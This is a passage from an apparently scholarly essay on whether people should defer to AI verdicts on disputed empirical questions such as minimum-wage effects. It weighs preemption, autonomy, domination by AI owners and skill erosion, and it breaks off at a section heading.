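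Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots, and found much the same thing in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents did almost all the searching, reading and data extraction for this review, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the agents' mistakes are unlikely to explain why an almost entirely different set of studies gave much the same result as the earlier one.

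People who make the final decision sometimes trust an AI too much and sometimes too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less, but they were still misled. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Other research found that people give too little weight to an AI when it is right. The radiologists' results are the most worrying for anyone who hopes that human review will catch an AI's errors, because the radiologists could have recognised many of those errors without the AI.

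The evidence for dividing up the work is more encouraging. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. A restaurant owner, for example, might let the AI estimate the minimum wage's effect across the state and tell it what she knows about her own staff. She would probably do worse if she read the AI's estimate and then corrected it by instinct.

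In all of these experiments, researchers could measure performance, for example by accuracy, speed or creative quality. The results show that when an AI is better than people at a task, people who use it but make the final decision tend to do worse than the AI alone. The results can't show whether an AI is better than people at questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Objections to preemption

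In a well-known counterexample to preemption, a doctor who has always given excellent advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Preemption seems to require the patient to believe she should. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be surer that nobody should take so many pills than that her doctor is reliable. If she is 99% confident in the doctor but 99.9999% confident that taking 4,000 pills an hour would be a mistake, she should conclude that something has gone wrong with the doctor.

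Jennifer Lackey doubts that a defender of preemption can give this answer. If the authority's word has replaced the patient's own reasons, it is hard to see what she could use to recognise the advice as absurd. The best reply is that the patient's knowledge of pills still counts when she decides whether to treat the doctor as an authority, even if it doesn't count afterwards. In the same way, a reader who knows that the dispute among the main studies is whether the minimum wage eliminates 0% or 3% of restaurant jobs could reject an AI's claim that a moderate rise would eliminate 90% of them. This works for extreme errors, but it wouldn't help her notice that an estimate of 1% should have been 3%.

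Lackey also worries about people who trust the wrong authorities. Someone who grows up in a closed community, and has learned to let its leaders' views replace her own reasons, may have no way to discover that the leaders are wrong. Lange thinks AI could make this worse because it can also choose what people read, in ways they can't see. He adds that people look for signs such as hesitation or incoherence when judging human experts, and that AI systems don't display these signs. That last claim is too strong for current chatbots, since some express doubt in a good share of their wrong answers, but an AI's wrong answers do often read just like its right ones.

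Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption can leave a person without her own grounds for a belief. Someone may have good, if incomplete, reasons for thinking that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs. If she lets an AI's verdict replace them, she may end up with the same belief but no idea why it is true. Jäger considers understanding one of the main aims of inquiry, so he counts this as a loss even when the verdict is correct. Defenders of preemption can answer that she can keep thinking about her reasons as long as she doesn't use them to decide how confident to be. That distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain in practice, since people have less cause to think about reasons that no longer affect their conclusions.

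### Lange's alternative

Lange defends a total evidence view of deference to AI, on which the AI's output contributes to a person's reasons without replacing them. In his detailed version, a user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference under any of four conditions:

| Condition | Example on the minimum wage |
| --- | --- |
| The question lies outside the area where people have validated the AI | Nobody has checked the AI's record on policies that researchers can't randomise |
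| Evidence suggests that the AI is biased or keeps making similar errors | Its answers lean towards whichever side has published more |
| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | Another leading AI puts the chance of small job losses at 50% instead of 80% |
| The user has reasons that the AI probably didn't consider | A restaurant owner knows which of her staff she would dismiss |

Lange argues that these conditions keep users involved, because users have to know enough to notice when one applies. He also thinks the conditions explain why it can be rational to distrust an AI. He accepts that few current systems would easily meet his standards. The closest are narrow tools such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical testing.

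This may not differ much from preemption with exceptions. When none of the four conditions applies, Lange tells the user to defer, and her own reasons then have no effect on what she believes. When one does apply, a defender of preemption could usually agree that the AI is not an authority on that question, or that the user should give it the missing information and ask again. In his general definition, Lange says that the AI's output should never replace the user's reasons, but his detailed rule allows it to do so most of the time.

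The two views come apart when the user isn't sure that the AI is a better judge than she is. One way to handle this is to take a weighted average. If *w* is her confidence that the AI is the better judge, her new probability is

*w* × (the AI's probability) + (1 − *w*) × (her own probability)

Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that a minimum wage increase causes small job losses, and an economist would have said 40%. She averages the two estimates, weighting the AI's by how sure she is that it is the better judge. If she is 99% sure, she ends up at 79.6%, almost the same as if she had simply adopted the AI's estimate. If she is only 60% sure, she ends up at 64%. Preemption, or replacing her own judgment with the AI's, suits cases like weather forecasts, where a long public record justifies near certainty that the forecaster is the better judge. Nobody has shown that an AI is better than economists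 at judging the effects of the minimum wage, so an economist has good reason to keep weighing her own evidence. A reader who has never read a study on the subject has much less evidence to weigh against the AI's estimate.

Taken strictly, Lange's validation requirement would suspend deference to AI on most disputed questions, because they have no established answers to check the AI against. But the condition about disagreement would protect people less and less as AI improves. If an AI became much more reliable than every economist, no economist would be "comparably reliable", so the condition wouldn't apply even if they all disagreed with the AI, unless another AI did too.

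### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

On the usual account, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than the people who rely on her. Many philosophers think that language models have no beliefs and therefore know nothing, in which case they can't be authorities. Rico Hauswald (2025) proposes a different account, in which users defer to a language model when they treat its output as a strong enough indicator of truth to adopt the belief it suggests. The output must be reliably connected with the truth, much like a thermometer reading, but the model doesn't have to believe anything.

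Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that if they produce bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true, they don't deserve the respect we owe to authorities. The second is that they can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for their answers or be accountable for them.

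Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, raises a fair question. A model could be indifferent to the truth and still be right 95% of the time, because its developers trained it to give correct answers. Indifference should worry us when nobody can measure how often the model is right. The argument from responsibility also has more force in those cases. A doctor can lose her licence for careless advice, which is a reason to expect her to be careful even about things patients can't check. An AI can't be penalised in this way, though its developer can lose customers or be successfully sued.

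*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, argues that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. It also argues that a person who uses an AI properly can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority, and that people should therefore trust the hybrid. This idea is attractive for a radiologist with a good imaging tool, but experiments suggest that when the AI alone is more accurate than the person, the hybrid will often be less accurate than the AI. A patient who only wants the right diagnosis would then have reason to prefer the AI alone, even if it isn't an expert. Ferrario and his colleagues could answer that the people in those hybrids weren't using the AI properly, but then it may be hard to find people who do.

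Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau, a critic who rejects the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They add that an AI might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that redefining words like "authority" helps much with the questions people care about. He suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness, while remembering that it isn't one and checking that the two are alike in the ways that matter for the question.

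Bell seems right about the practical issue. The minimum wage verdict is just as likely to be true whether it comes from an authority, an instrument or a hybrid, though which of these it comes from may affect whom to blame if the verdict is wrong.

### Trust as willingness to let a source decide

*Deference done better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst and colleagues, offers an account of deference that applies to any source of probabilities, whether or not it has a mind. Good experts are often modest, meaning that they aren't certain they deserve deference. The simplest rule, which is to adopt whatever probability the expert gives, contradicts itself when applied to them. Suppose an AI is 80% sure that it is the best source on labour markets, and that it is in fact the best. On that supposition, the rule requires you to adopt all its opinions, including its 80% confidence that it is the best. But your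 confidence must be 100%, because you have already supposed that it is.

Dorst and his colleagues propose instead that deferring to a source means preferring to make any decision with its probabilities rather than your own, while keeping your own goals. They prove that it is rational to defer in this sense exactly when you always expect the source's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

A restaurant owner deciding whether to sign a lease on a second restaurant before the minimum wage goes up could use that decision to test whether she trusts the AI. If she would rather rely on the AI's probabilities than on her own, she already trusts it on this question. If she says she trusts it but wouldn't let its estimate affect her decision, she probably doesn't expect it to be more accurate than she is.

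The condition is demanding because it covers every decision that depends on the source's opinions, so an AI with a better average record can still fail it. The imaginary AI that did well on ordinary states and badly on states with new labour laws would be a good guide to most hiring decisions, but a poor one for an owner whose state had just rewritten its labour laws. She could still defer to it on the ordinary states. The theorem also takes her expectations as given, so it doesn't establish whether she has good grounds for expecting the AI to be accurate.

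### When an AI contradicts the experts

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss three common answers to what should happen when an AI and a doctor disagree: defer to the AI, let the doctor overrule it, or ask another doctor. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would give no drugs and watch the patient closely.

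Pozzi and colleagues think each answer is right in some cases but not in general. The AI can compare the patient with many similar ones, but the doctor has heard the patient's worries about bleeding and seen that the patient is stable, so both could be partly right. Pozzi and colleagues recommend working out what kind of disagreement it is before trying to resolve it. Part of this disagreement may not be factual, since it depends on how much risk of bleeding is worth accepting to reduce the risk from the clot. An AI and a group of economists might likewise agree that a higher minimum wage would eliminate 1% of jobs and disagree only about whether to call that small.

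If the disagreement is factual, the answer depends on how reliable the expert consensus is on questions of that kind. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the experts', the chances are:

| How often the expert consensus is right | Chance that the AI is right when it contradicts the consensus |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 89% |
| 85% | 77% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 16% |

People should doubt an AI that contradicts a very strong consensus, even if its overall record is excellent. If it denied that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, a fault in the AI would be far more likely than an error by almost every climate scientist. But if an AI with the same record contradicted a weak consensus on a question with little evidence, the AI would probably be right. Nobody has measured how often the consensus is right on most disputed questions, so people have to guess how reliable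 it is. Where experts have no consensus, as with labour economists on the minimum wage, an AI that gives a verdict contradicts only some of them.

The AI's argument can matter more than its record. Once mathematicians had checked the AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, anyone who stuck with the old consensus would have been relying on an opinion the experts had given up. Outside mathematics, an AI might point to a data error or a study that a field had overlooked. A layperson who can't judge the point could wait for specialists to assess it. If they find a specific flaw in the AI's argument, that is good evidence against it. If they reject its conclusion without finding anything wrong with its reasons, that is weaker evidence. If they haven't looked at the argument yet, their consensus reflects only what they thought without it.

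People cannot always wait. A patient who needs treatment today has to act on the source she expects to be more accurate, while considering how bad each possible mistake would be. She might reasonably take a harmless drug that an AI recommends against her doctors' advice, but refuse a dangerous operation on the same evidence.

### When AI systems contradict each other

Hauswald compares choosing between two AI systems with the older problem of choosing between two human experts. The same kinds of evidence help in both cases, above all track records. But AI systems' errors overlap, which makes their disagreements easier to interpret than one might expect.

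Suppose one AI is right on 95% of questions and another on 90%. If their errors are independent, the better one is right in 68% of their disagreements. If instead the weaker AI also misses 40 of every 50 questions that the better one misses, they disagree less often. The better AI is then right in 86% of their disagreements, because the weaker one is rarely right when the better one is wrong. In both cases, a user who sees them disagree should still believe the better AI, but with less confidence than before she asked the other one.

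When two AIs disagree about the effect of the minimum wage, a person often won't know which is better. The leading models score similarly on many tests, and nobody has measured how accurate they are on this question. She can first check that both are answering the same question, since one may have assumed a rise to $10 an hour and the other a rise to $20. She can then give each AI the other's reasons and ask for a reply. If one says the other relied on a study that counts jobs per resident, she can check whether the study does that.

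If two AIs continue to disagree and a person has no reason to prefer one, she should settle on something in between. If one gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and the other gives it 50%, she should consider it about 65% likely. Many people will be tempted to keep asking different chatbots until one agrees with them, but then they will end up believing what they believed at the start, however reliable the chatbots are.

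## The argument from autonomy

The argument from autonomy is that people have a claim to form their beliefs by their own judgement, and that an AI's verdict displaces that judgement. On this view, a person who defers to a reliable AI may be more likely to believe the truth, yet still have reason to want to reach her own conclusion.

"By their own judgement" could mean three things: relying only on oneself, deciding for oneself whom to rely on, or understanding why one's beliefs are true. A voter who believes that a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs relies on herself if she has worked through the employment data. She decides for herself whom to rely on if she took the answer from a source with a good record and would drop that source if its record got worse. She understands the answer if she can explain why so few jobs disappear, perhaps because employers had been holding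 wages down. She may trust a good source without understanding the answer, or understand it because a teacher explained it to her.

The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini also separates self-reliance from rational self-government, but she prefers a third view of autonomy, in which autonomous people are answerable for their beliefs. Such people form, revise and keep their beliefs responsibly, in light of their own reasons. The voter could arguably meet this standard by explaining either the economics or why she trusts her source.

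### Relying only on oneself

Kant made thinking for oneself one of his three rules for avoiding error. In 2006 the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker described, but did not recommend, the purest form of this ideal, a person who accepts only what she has found out for herself. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Fricker as saying that anyone like us who tried to live this way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Such a person would be incoherent, for example, if her own evidence showed that her doctor was usually right, because she would have to ignore that evidence to refuse to believe the doctor.

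Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, called self-reliance a "romantic ideal". He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, but he had evidence for neither. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He thought that trying to be self-reliant about everything would make his beliefs cruder and less reliable, and therefore less rational.

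Hardwig argues that if an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary research, then the layperson has good reason to believe the claim, even without any of the expert's evidence. The layperson can still raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good ones. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

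Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data about 50 more. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If self-reliance were necessary for knowledge, nobody would know what the experiment found.

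As AI becomes more reliable, a person who insists on self-reliance gives up a better source. But self-reliance was never a good reason for epistemic neutrality. Someone who reads a chatbot's balanced account of the minimum wage relies on it to know what Dube found, what his critics found, and which other studies exist. A strictly self-reliant reader would have to reject that account as well as the chatbot's verdict.

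A more modest version is that people should be self-reliant about a few subjects of their choosing. Hardwig allows this, since he says that people can choose where to be autonomous, but they still need a reason to do it. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, points out that someone who takes a question seriously should use the best route to the answer, which usually isn't thinking about it herself. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, rejects two ways in which thinking for oneself might benefit the thinker, and suggests that people should sometimes do it because it benefits the group. If he is right, this reason belongs with the argument from fallibility rather than autonomy, because independent judgement helps a group to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

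Hardwig argues that laypeople should defer to experts, but he accepts that when experts are divided, a layperson has no method for deciding what to believe unless she can rank them and follow the best one. Otherwise she should suspend judgement or, if she can't, admit that she is believing on some non-rational basis. It would be hard to demonstrate that an AI was more reliable than every economist, but if someone did, the AI would rank first, and Hardwig's argument would give her more reason to defer on disputed economic questions than she has now.

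### Governing whom one relies on

In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed a standard of autonomy that people can meet. As Matheson and Lougheed quote him, an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement if she can give independent reasons for thinking it is likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. She doesn't need to know the other person's reasons. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, likewise argues that believing on authority can be justified even for people who accept the modern value of autonomy.

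If autonomy means self-government, people can accept an AI's verdict without giving up their own judgement. A restaurant owner who compares several forecasters, picks the one with the best record and adopts its estimate has used her judgement to choose a forecaster rather than to assess the labour market herself. Deferring to an AI autonomously becomes easier as the AI becomes more reliable and the evidence of its reliability improves.

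Many people use the chatbot that came with their phone and have never looked at its record. Their trust might be well placed, but they aren't deciding for themselves how much to trust it. A published record of how often the chatbot is right would help them do that, whereas a balanced account of the minimum wage doesn't give them this information.

Withdrawing trust raises a more serious difficulty. A user can stop using an AI at any time, but to stop for a good reason she needs some sign that it has become less reliable. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of its forecasts about jobs. Each year she checks 20 of them against the official figures, and she will stop trusting the AI if four or more are wrong. While its accuracy stays at 95%, she has less than a 2% chance of dropping it by mistake in any year. If its accuracy falls to 70%, she has an 89% chance of noticing within a year. Her trust is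 meaningfully revocable because it responds to evidence.

Checking the AI's track record fails if the AI gets worse only on questions whose answers can't be verified. Its forecasts of next year's employment could stay 95% accurate while its estimates of how the minimum wage affected employment drifted towards whatever its owner preferred. A user would be free to stop trusting the AI but would have no way of knowing that she should.

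People have a similar problem with human experts, and Hardwig explains why it is usually tolerable. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert if she has grounds to think he is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig says such suspicions matter less among experts, because they can test each other's arguments and will expose those who are dishonest. Laypeople benefit from this checking without having to understand it. But if an AI gets far enough ahead of every economist, no human can check its arguments, and other AI systems may share its errors.

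Reliability gives people better reasons to trust an AI at first, but it can weaken self-government by later leaving them unable to review that decision. To stay able to review it, they would have to keep some checks that don't depend on the AI, such as economists who can rerun parts of an analysis themselves and statistical offices that count jobs by surveying employers. Those checks cost money, and they will look wasteful as long as the AI keeps passing them.

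### Understanding why the answer is true

A person can learn many truths by believing whatever a reliable source tells her, but Matheson and Lougheed note that she wouldn't thereby gain understanding, which partly involves seeing how things fit together. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the source making errors, since even a fully reliable AI could give verdicts that don't explain anything. In that respect it resembles Mill's complaint about people who hold true opinions without knowing the grounds for them.

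But a reader who is given a verdict can still understand a dispute better than one who is given a balanced account. One reader could memorise from a balanced account that some economists find job losses and others don't, and have no idea why they disagree. Another could be told that job losses are probably small, and then read why employers with the power to hold wages down might not cut staff, and how counting jobs per resident can hide a loss. If understanding is what matters, the AI should explain its answers well, whether or not it gives a verdict. The best reply is that people who already have the answer won't bother with the explanation, but that claim about how people behave needs evidence of its own.

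How much people lose by not understanding something also depends on the subject. According to Matheson and Lougheed, the philosopher Joseph Shieber thinks Kant's advice should apply only to philosophical, moral and mathematical questions. Many people find something wrong with adopting a moral belief on somebody else's word, but few see a problem with asking an archaeologist how old a pot is. Asking an expert how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates is more like asking the archaeologist than like adopting a moral belief on somebody's word.

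Understanding helps a voter apply an answer to new cases. If she knows why raising the minimum wage to $12 eliminated few jobs, she has some idea whether raising it to $20 would be different. Someone who knows only the verdict on $12 has to ask again, but a very reliable AI will give her a better answer than she could have worked out herself. So the practical value of understanding falls as AI improves, and its defenders have to rely more on the claim that it is worth having for its own sake. Many people think it is, at least on subjects they care about, but it is less clear that everyone has to care about labour economics.

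### Questions that people should decide for themselves

Raz's theory of authority, which supplied the case for letting an authority's view replace one's own, also limits that case. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz pairs the normal justification thesis with an independence condition, which requires that acting on the best reasons be more important than deciding for oneself on the matter in question. Choosing a husband is an obvious case where this condition might fail. Even if a matchmaker would choose better, a woman may reasonably think it more important to choose for herself.

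Raz was writing about action. If his condition also applied to belief, it would rule out deference on any question where answering for oneself matters more than answering correctly. It is hard to find a disputed empirical question like that.

The argument from autonomy applies poorly to the minimum wage, because the harm from a mistake falls largely on other people. If voters raise it because they wrongly believe that few jobs will disappear, restaurant workers lose theirs. Citizens should decide for themselves whether to raise it, even if an AI would decide better. But being wrong about the effects doesn't give a citizen any more control over that decision. If she votes for a rise because she wants low-paid workers to earn more in total, and it makes them earn less, her mistake has defeated her purpose.

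The argument from autonomy looks more promising for a medical prognosis, since the patient is the person most affected. Imagine a woman with cancer who thinks she has a 60% chance of living five more years, and an AI with an excellent record that puts it at 30%. She should decide whether to hear the number, who else may hear it, and whether to spend the time on another round of treatment or at home. Her doctors should respect her choice even if they think she would be better off choosing differently. But the probability itself is not hers to decide, and if she refuses treatment because she trusts her own 60%, she may lose years that she wanted. Hardwig takes a strict view of a related case, saying that a patient whose doctors disagree should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on her condition.

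The condition has more force when holding a belief helps to make it true. Suppose an AI tells a smoker that he has a 20% chance of giving up this year. The AI is making an ordinary forecast, but the outcome is partly the smoker's decision, and he may stop trying if he treats the forecast as settled. He can accept that only 20% of people like him succeed and still regard his own success as partly up to him.

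Sometimes people also want to work out the answer themselves. A student with an economics assignment or a reader halfway through a detective novel may prefer that to being told immediately, and an AI should not volunteer the answer to either of them. But they have chosen to work it out, and an AI that withheld its conclusions from everyone would also withhold them from people who had not made that choice.

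### Practical judgement and the perfect AI

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued in 2022 that AI threatens practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation well. For Aristotle, people flourish by exercising reason, and they become good at practical judgement only by practising it. As AI takes over decisions about hiring, lending and policing, people get less practice. Eisikovits and Feldman assume for the sake of argument that the AI decides more fairly than people do, so their worry applies even when the AI is right.

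Eisikovits and Feldman's main example is Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months and let him work during the day, although the minimum sentence was two years. He served his time and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court required the minimum. Forer imposed it, then resigned because she didn't want to be a judge who couldn't use her own judgment. Eisikovits and Feldman think that decisions made by AI will demoralise people in a similar way.

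They take seriously the objection that people harmed by bad human decisions would prefer better ones. They answer that people also value being able to judge, so society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth losing that. They add that someone who stops judging at work may get worse at it elsewhere. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang replies that advanced AI could help people develop practical wisdom, given the right accountability arrangements.

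Forer's case is less of a problem for factual verdicts than for automated decisions. The higher court took away her power to decide. An AI that told her the man had a 5% chance of robbing anyone again would have left her that power, and she would still have had to weigh his children, his victim and the requirements of the law. Eisikovits and Feldman could answer that judging from a man's story how dangerous he is is part of practical wisdom. That seems right, so a judge who always asked an AI would lose some practice, though much less than a judge who had to impose a sentence somebody else had chosen.

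Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku (2024) try to reconcile this worry with Bostrom's principle that people should defer to a superintelligence. They imagine a perfect superintelligence, both immensely capable and in line with human values, and propose a "principle of epistemic heed", under which people should exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence's opinion whenever possible. A person first reaches her own judgement, then tries to understand the AI's opinion and the reasoning and data behind it. If the two differ, she takes seriously that the AI is in a better position to judge and tries to learn where she went wrong. She takes both views into account in her final decision, and tends to follow the AI when it is clearly better placed.

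The distinction between heeding and deferring probably disappears when the AI is perfect. If she knows the AI is never wrong, she knows she is mistaken whenever they disagree. She can adopt its answer and end up with the same belief as if she had deferred. Or she can keep her own, but then she knowingly believes something false and gives up the protection from error that Tsai and Ku wanted to keep. To avoid error, a judgement that "takes both into account" has to give her own opinion no weight.

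She does reach her conclusion differently, because she has thought about the question and may now understand the answer. Tsai and Ku defend the extra effort by comparing it to walking, which people still do although cars are faster, because it is good for them. The comparison is partly fair, but a walker reaches her destination on foot, whereas someone who heeds a perfect AI thinks for the exercise and then accepts the AI's answer. That may be a good way to live, but it is still a form of deference, and Zagzebski's version of deference already permits the added thinking.

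If the AI is imperfect, a person can take its answer seriously and still reach a different one, because the AI may be wrong when they disagree. She then needs to be good at telling whether the mistake is hers, and the experiments in which people had the last word suggest that many people are not good at this.

In either case, the user can heed the AI's opinion only if the AI states it, which a purely balanced account would not do. An AI that followed the principle would ask the user for her own estimate of the job losses, then give its own and explain the difference.

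### Depending on a source that someone else controls

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. The standard example is a slave whose kind master always lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that on modern versions of this view, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom, however much she is allowed to do.

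Robert Sparrow applied the idea to AI in 2023, arguing that people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence even if it never harmed them, because it could. A chatbot that is always right about facts raises a similar objection, with its owner in the master's place. Suppose hundreds of millions of people take its word on the minimum wage, and the company that owns it could change the answer overnight but never has. Republican theorists would say that its users have already lost some freedom, because what they believe, and how they vote as a result, depends on the company's goodwill. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a comparable case about the algorithms behind social media and online advertising, which people have little power over and which can influence their thoughts without their noticing.

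The objection applies only if "always right" means that the AI has been right so far and will go on being right if nobody interferes. If nothing could make it wrong, its owner could not corrupt it. For any AI that somebody can retrain, greater reliability makes the objection stronger, because people have more reason to depend on a better source, which gives whoever controls it more power over them.

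Niko Kolodny has challenged the role republicans give to freedom from domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists disagree even about which unjust relations a theory of domination most needs to explain. If the mere ability to mislead someone counts as domination, every doctor dominates her patients. A sensible response is that degree matters. A patient can see another doctor, and a medical board can take away the first one's licence, but users of a dominant chatbot may have no comparable protection.

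Competition would provide some protection against slanted answers. If users can move to another chatbot, each owner has less to gain from slanting its answers. But users will move only if they notice the slant, and competition does little good if one government can pressure all the companies at once.

Auditors could help people notice when chatbots' answers change, by asking each chatbot the same thousand questions every week and publishing any differences. If a chatbot's stated chance of small job losses fell from 80% to 50% in a week when no new study had appeared, the company would have to explain why. But auditors can detect a change more easily than they can tell whether it is an improvement, and they can't detect a slant that was there from the beginning.

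Public control is the reply that best fits republican theory, in which power counts as domination only when the people subject to it can't control or contest it. A law could require companies to announce changes to how their chatbots handle disputed facts, and let outsiders challenge those changes before an independent body. Public control doesn't require government ownership, which would be a risky way to protect the truth about a policy the government wants to defend. Individuals could also protect themselves by running a copy of a model on their own computers, where the developer can't alter it, although the copy would gradually go out of date.

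None of these remedies involves neutrality. An owner could mislead people about the minimum wage with an account that presents both sides, by leaving out a study or describing one side's evidence more favorably. That might be harder to catch than a verdict that moves from 80% to 50%.

### An AI that is never wrong

Suppose an AI never makes mistakes on empirical questions, but no human can follow its reasons. It correctly announces that a planned rise in one state's minimum wage will eliminate 0.8% of restaurant jobs. The argument from fallibility doesn't apply here, so any remaining objection must have another basis.

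| What a person might value | What she could still object to | Whether a balanced account would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relying on herself | She has to take the AI's word | No; she would take its word about the studies |
| Governing whom she relies on | She can't be sure that it will stay reliable | No |
| Understanding | Nobody can explain why the figure is 0.8% | Partly; she would learn the reasons that people have found |
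| Practising her judgement | She has less need to weigh evidence | Yes, if she then weighs it |
| Freedom from domination | Its owner could restrict or sell access to the answers | No; the owner could restrict the account too |

The worry about whether the AI will stay reliable arises because the people in this scenario don't know what it assumes about the AI's reliability. They know only that the AI has been right every time anyone could check. An AI that had recently stopped being infallible would have the same record, except for any errors discovered since. People might be right to trust the AI almost completely on next year's job figures and still want some way to check its answers about causes.

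This loss of understanding may not be permanent. People could ask the AI what a minimum wage of $12, $15 or $20 would do in cities and in small towns, with and without a recession, and treat its replies as the results of experiments that nobody could afford to run. At present, economists can study only the increases that governments have made, under the conditions at the time. Only an AI that gave verdicts could supply them with a million correct answers, which would let them test their theories properly and perhaps understand the minimum wage much better than they do now.

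Practice at judging is the only item in the table that a balanced account would clearly help with. How much practice people need, and whether they lose the skill without it, are empirical questions. People might well want to keep practicing in case the AI became unavailable, or because they enjoy it, as they still play chess decades after computers became better at the game.

### Refusing a verdict to someone who asks

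Withholding a verdict can also conflict with a person's autonomy. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI whether a higher minimum wage is likely to reduce employment in her state. The AI has concluded that it probably won't, but it gives her only an even-handed summary of the literature, even when she asks what it thinks. Although she is an adult who asked a clear question, somebody else has decided that she is better off without the answer.

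Philosophers call a related practice epistemic paternalism. As Matheson and Lougheed describe it, one person withholds evidence from another to make the other more likely to reach the truth. In their example, a judge keeps certain evidence from a juror because the judge thinks it would mislead her. Alvin Goldman has defended the practice in such cases, arguing that nobody can assess all the evidence on everything.

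A reliable AI's verdict is also evidence, and often the best evidence in the conversation. Withholding it makes the restaurant owner less likely to reach the truth, so the judge's excuse doesn't apply. This effect grows as the AI becomes more reliable. A defender of neutrality would have to say that the owner gains something else, such as understanding or practice. Both are valuable, but she didn't ask for them, and the AI could offer them along with its answer.

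The developer might reply that it withholds verdicts for the sake of society, because people who think separately correct each other's mistakes. That could be a good reason in some cases, but withholding verdicts for that reason doesn't respect her autonomy, because she has to accept a worse answer for other people's benefit. At a minimum, the AI should tell her that it has a view and won't share it, so that she can look for one elsewhere.

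Some people would rather not hear the AI's verdict, and once they have heard it they can't judge without it. This gives the AI a reason to ask before answering when it doubts that someone wants its verdict, as it might with a student. Robert Mark Simpson, in a chapter that Matheson and Lougheed summarise, argues that anyone who controls information for other inquirers should consult them about what they are trying to find out. A student could then ask the AI to question her and withhold its conclusion until she has reached her own, while the restaurant owner could get her estimate immediately.

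## What deference does to human skill and understanding

Deferring to a reliable AI could weaken some parts of a person's epistemic agency and leave others alone. An economist who always asks a chatbot about the minimum wage may get worse at estimating job losses herself, but still be able to spot a mistake in the chatbot's answer. At least five abilities could change separately:

| Ability | Example on the minimum wage | How deference could weaken it |
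| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering | Estimating how many jobs a rise will eliminate | She gets less practice |
| Checking | Noticing that a comparison counts jobs per resident | She stops looking for errors |
| Understanding | Explaining why employers might keep their staff | She learns the answer without the reasons |
| Choosing what to ask | Wondering whether small towns lose more jobs | The AI suggests a question before she thinks of one |
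| Adding to shared knowledge | Publishing a new comparison of states | She sees little point in research that an AI could do |

Marchal and colleagues use "epistemic agency" in a narrow sense for examining and changing one's own beliefs, and in a broad sense for changing what other people know or how they weigh evidence. Experiments have mostly measured whether people can answer questions, and sometimes whether they can check answers. There is much less evidence about choosing which questions to ask, although Marchal and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's curiosity by solving problems before they have put them into words.

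### Doctors who look for growths with AI

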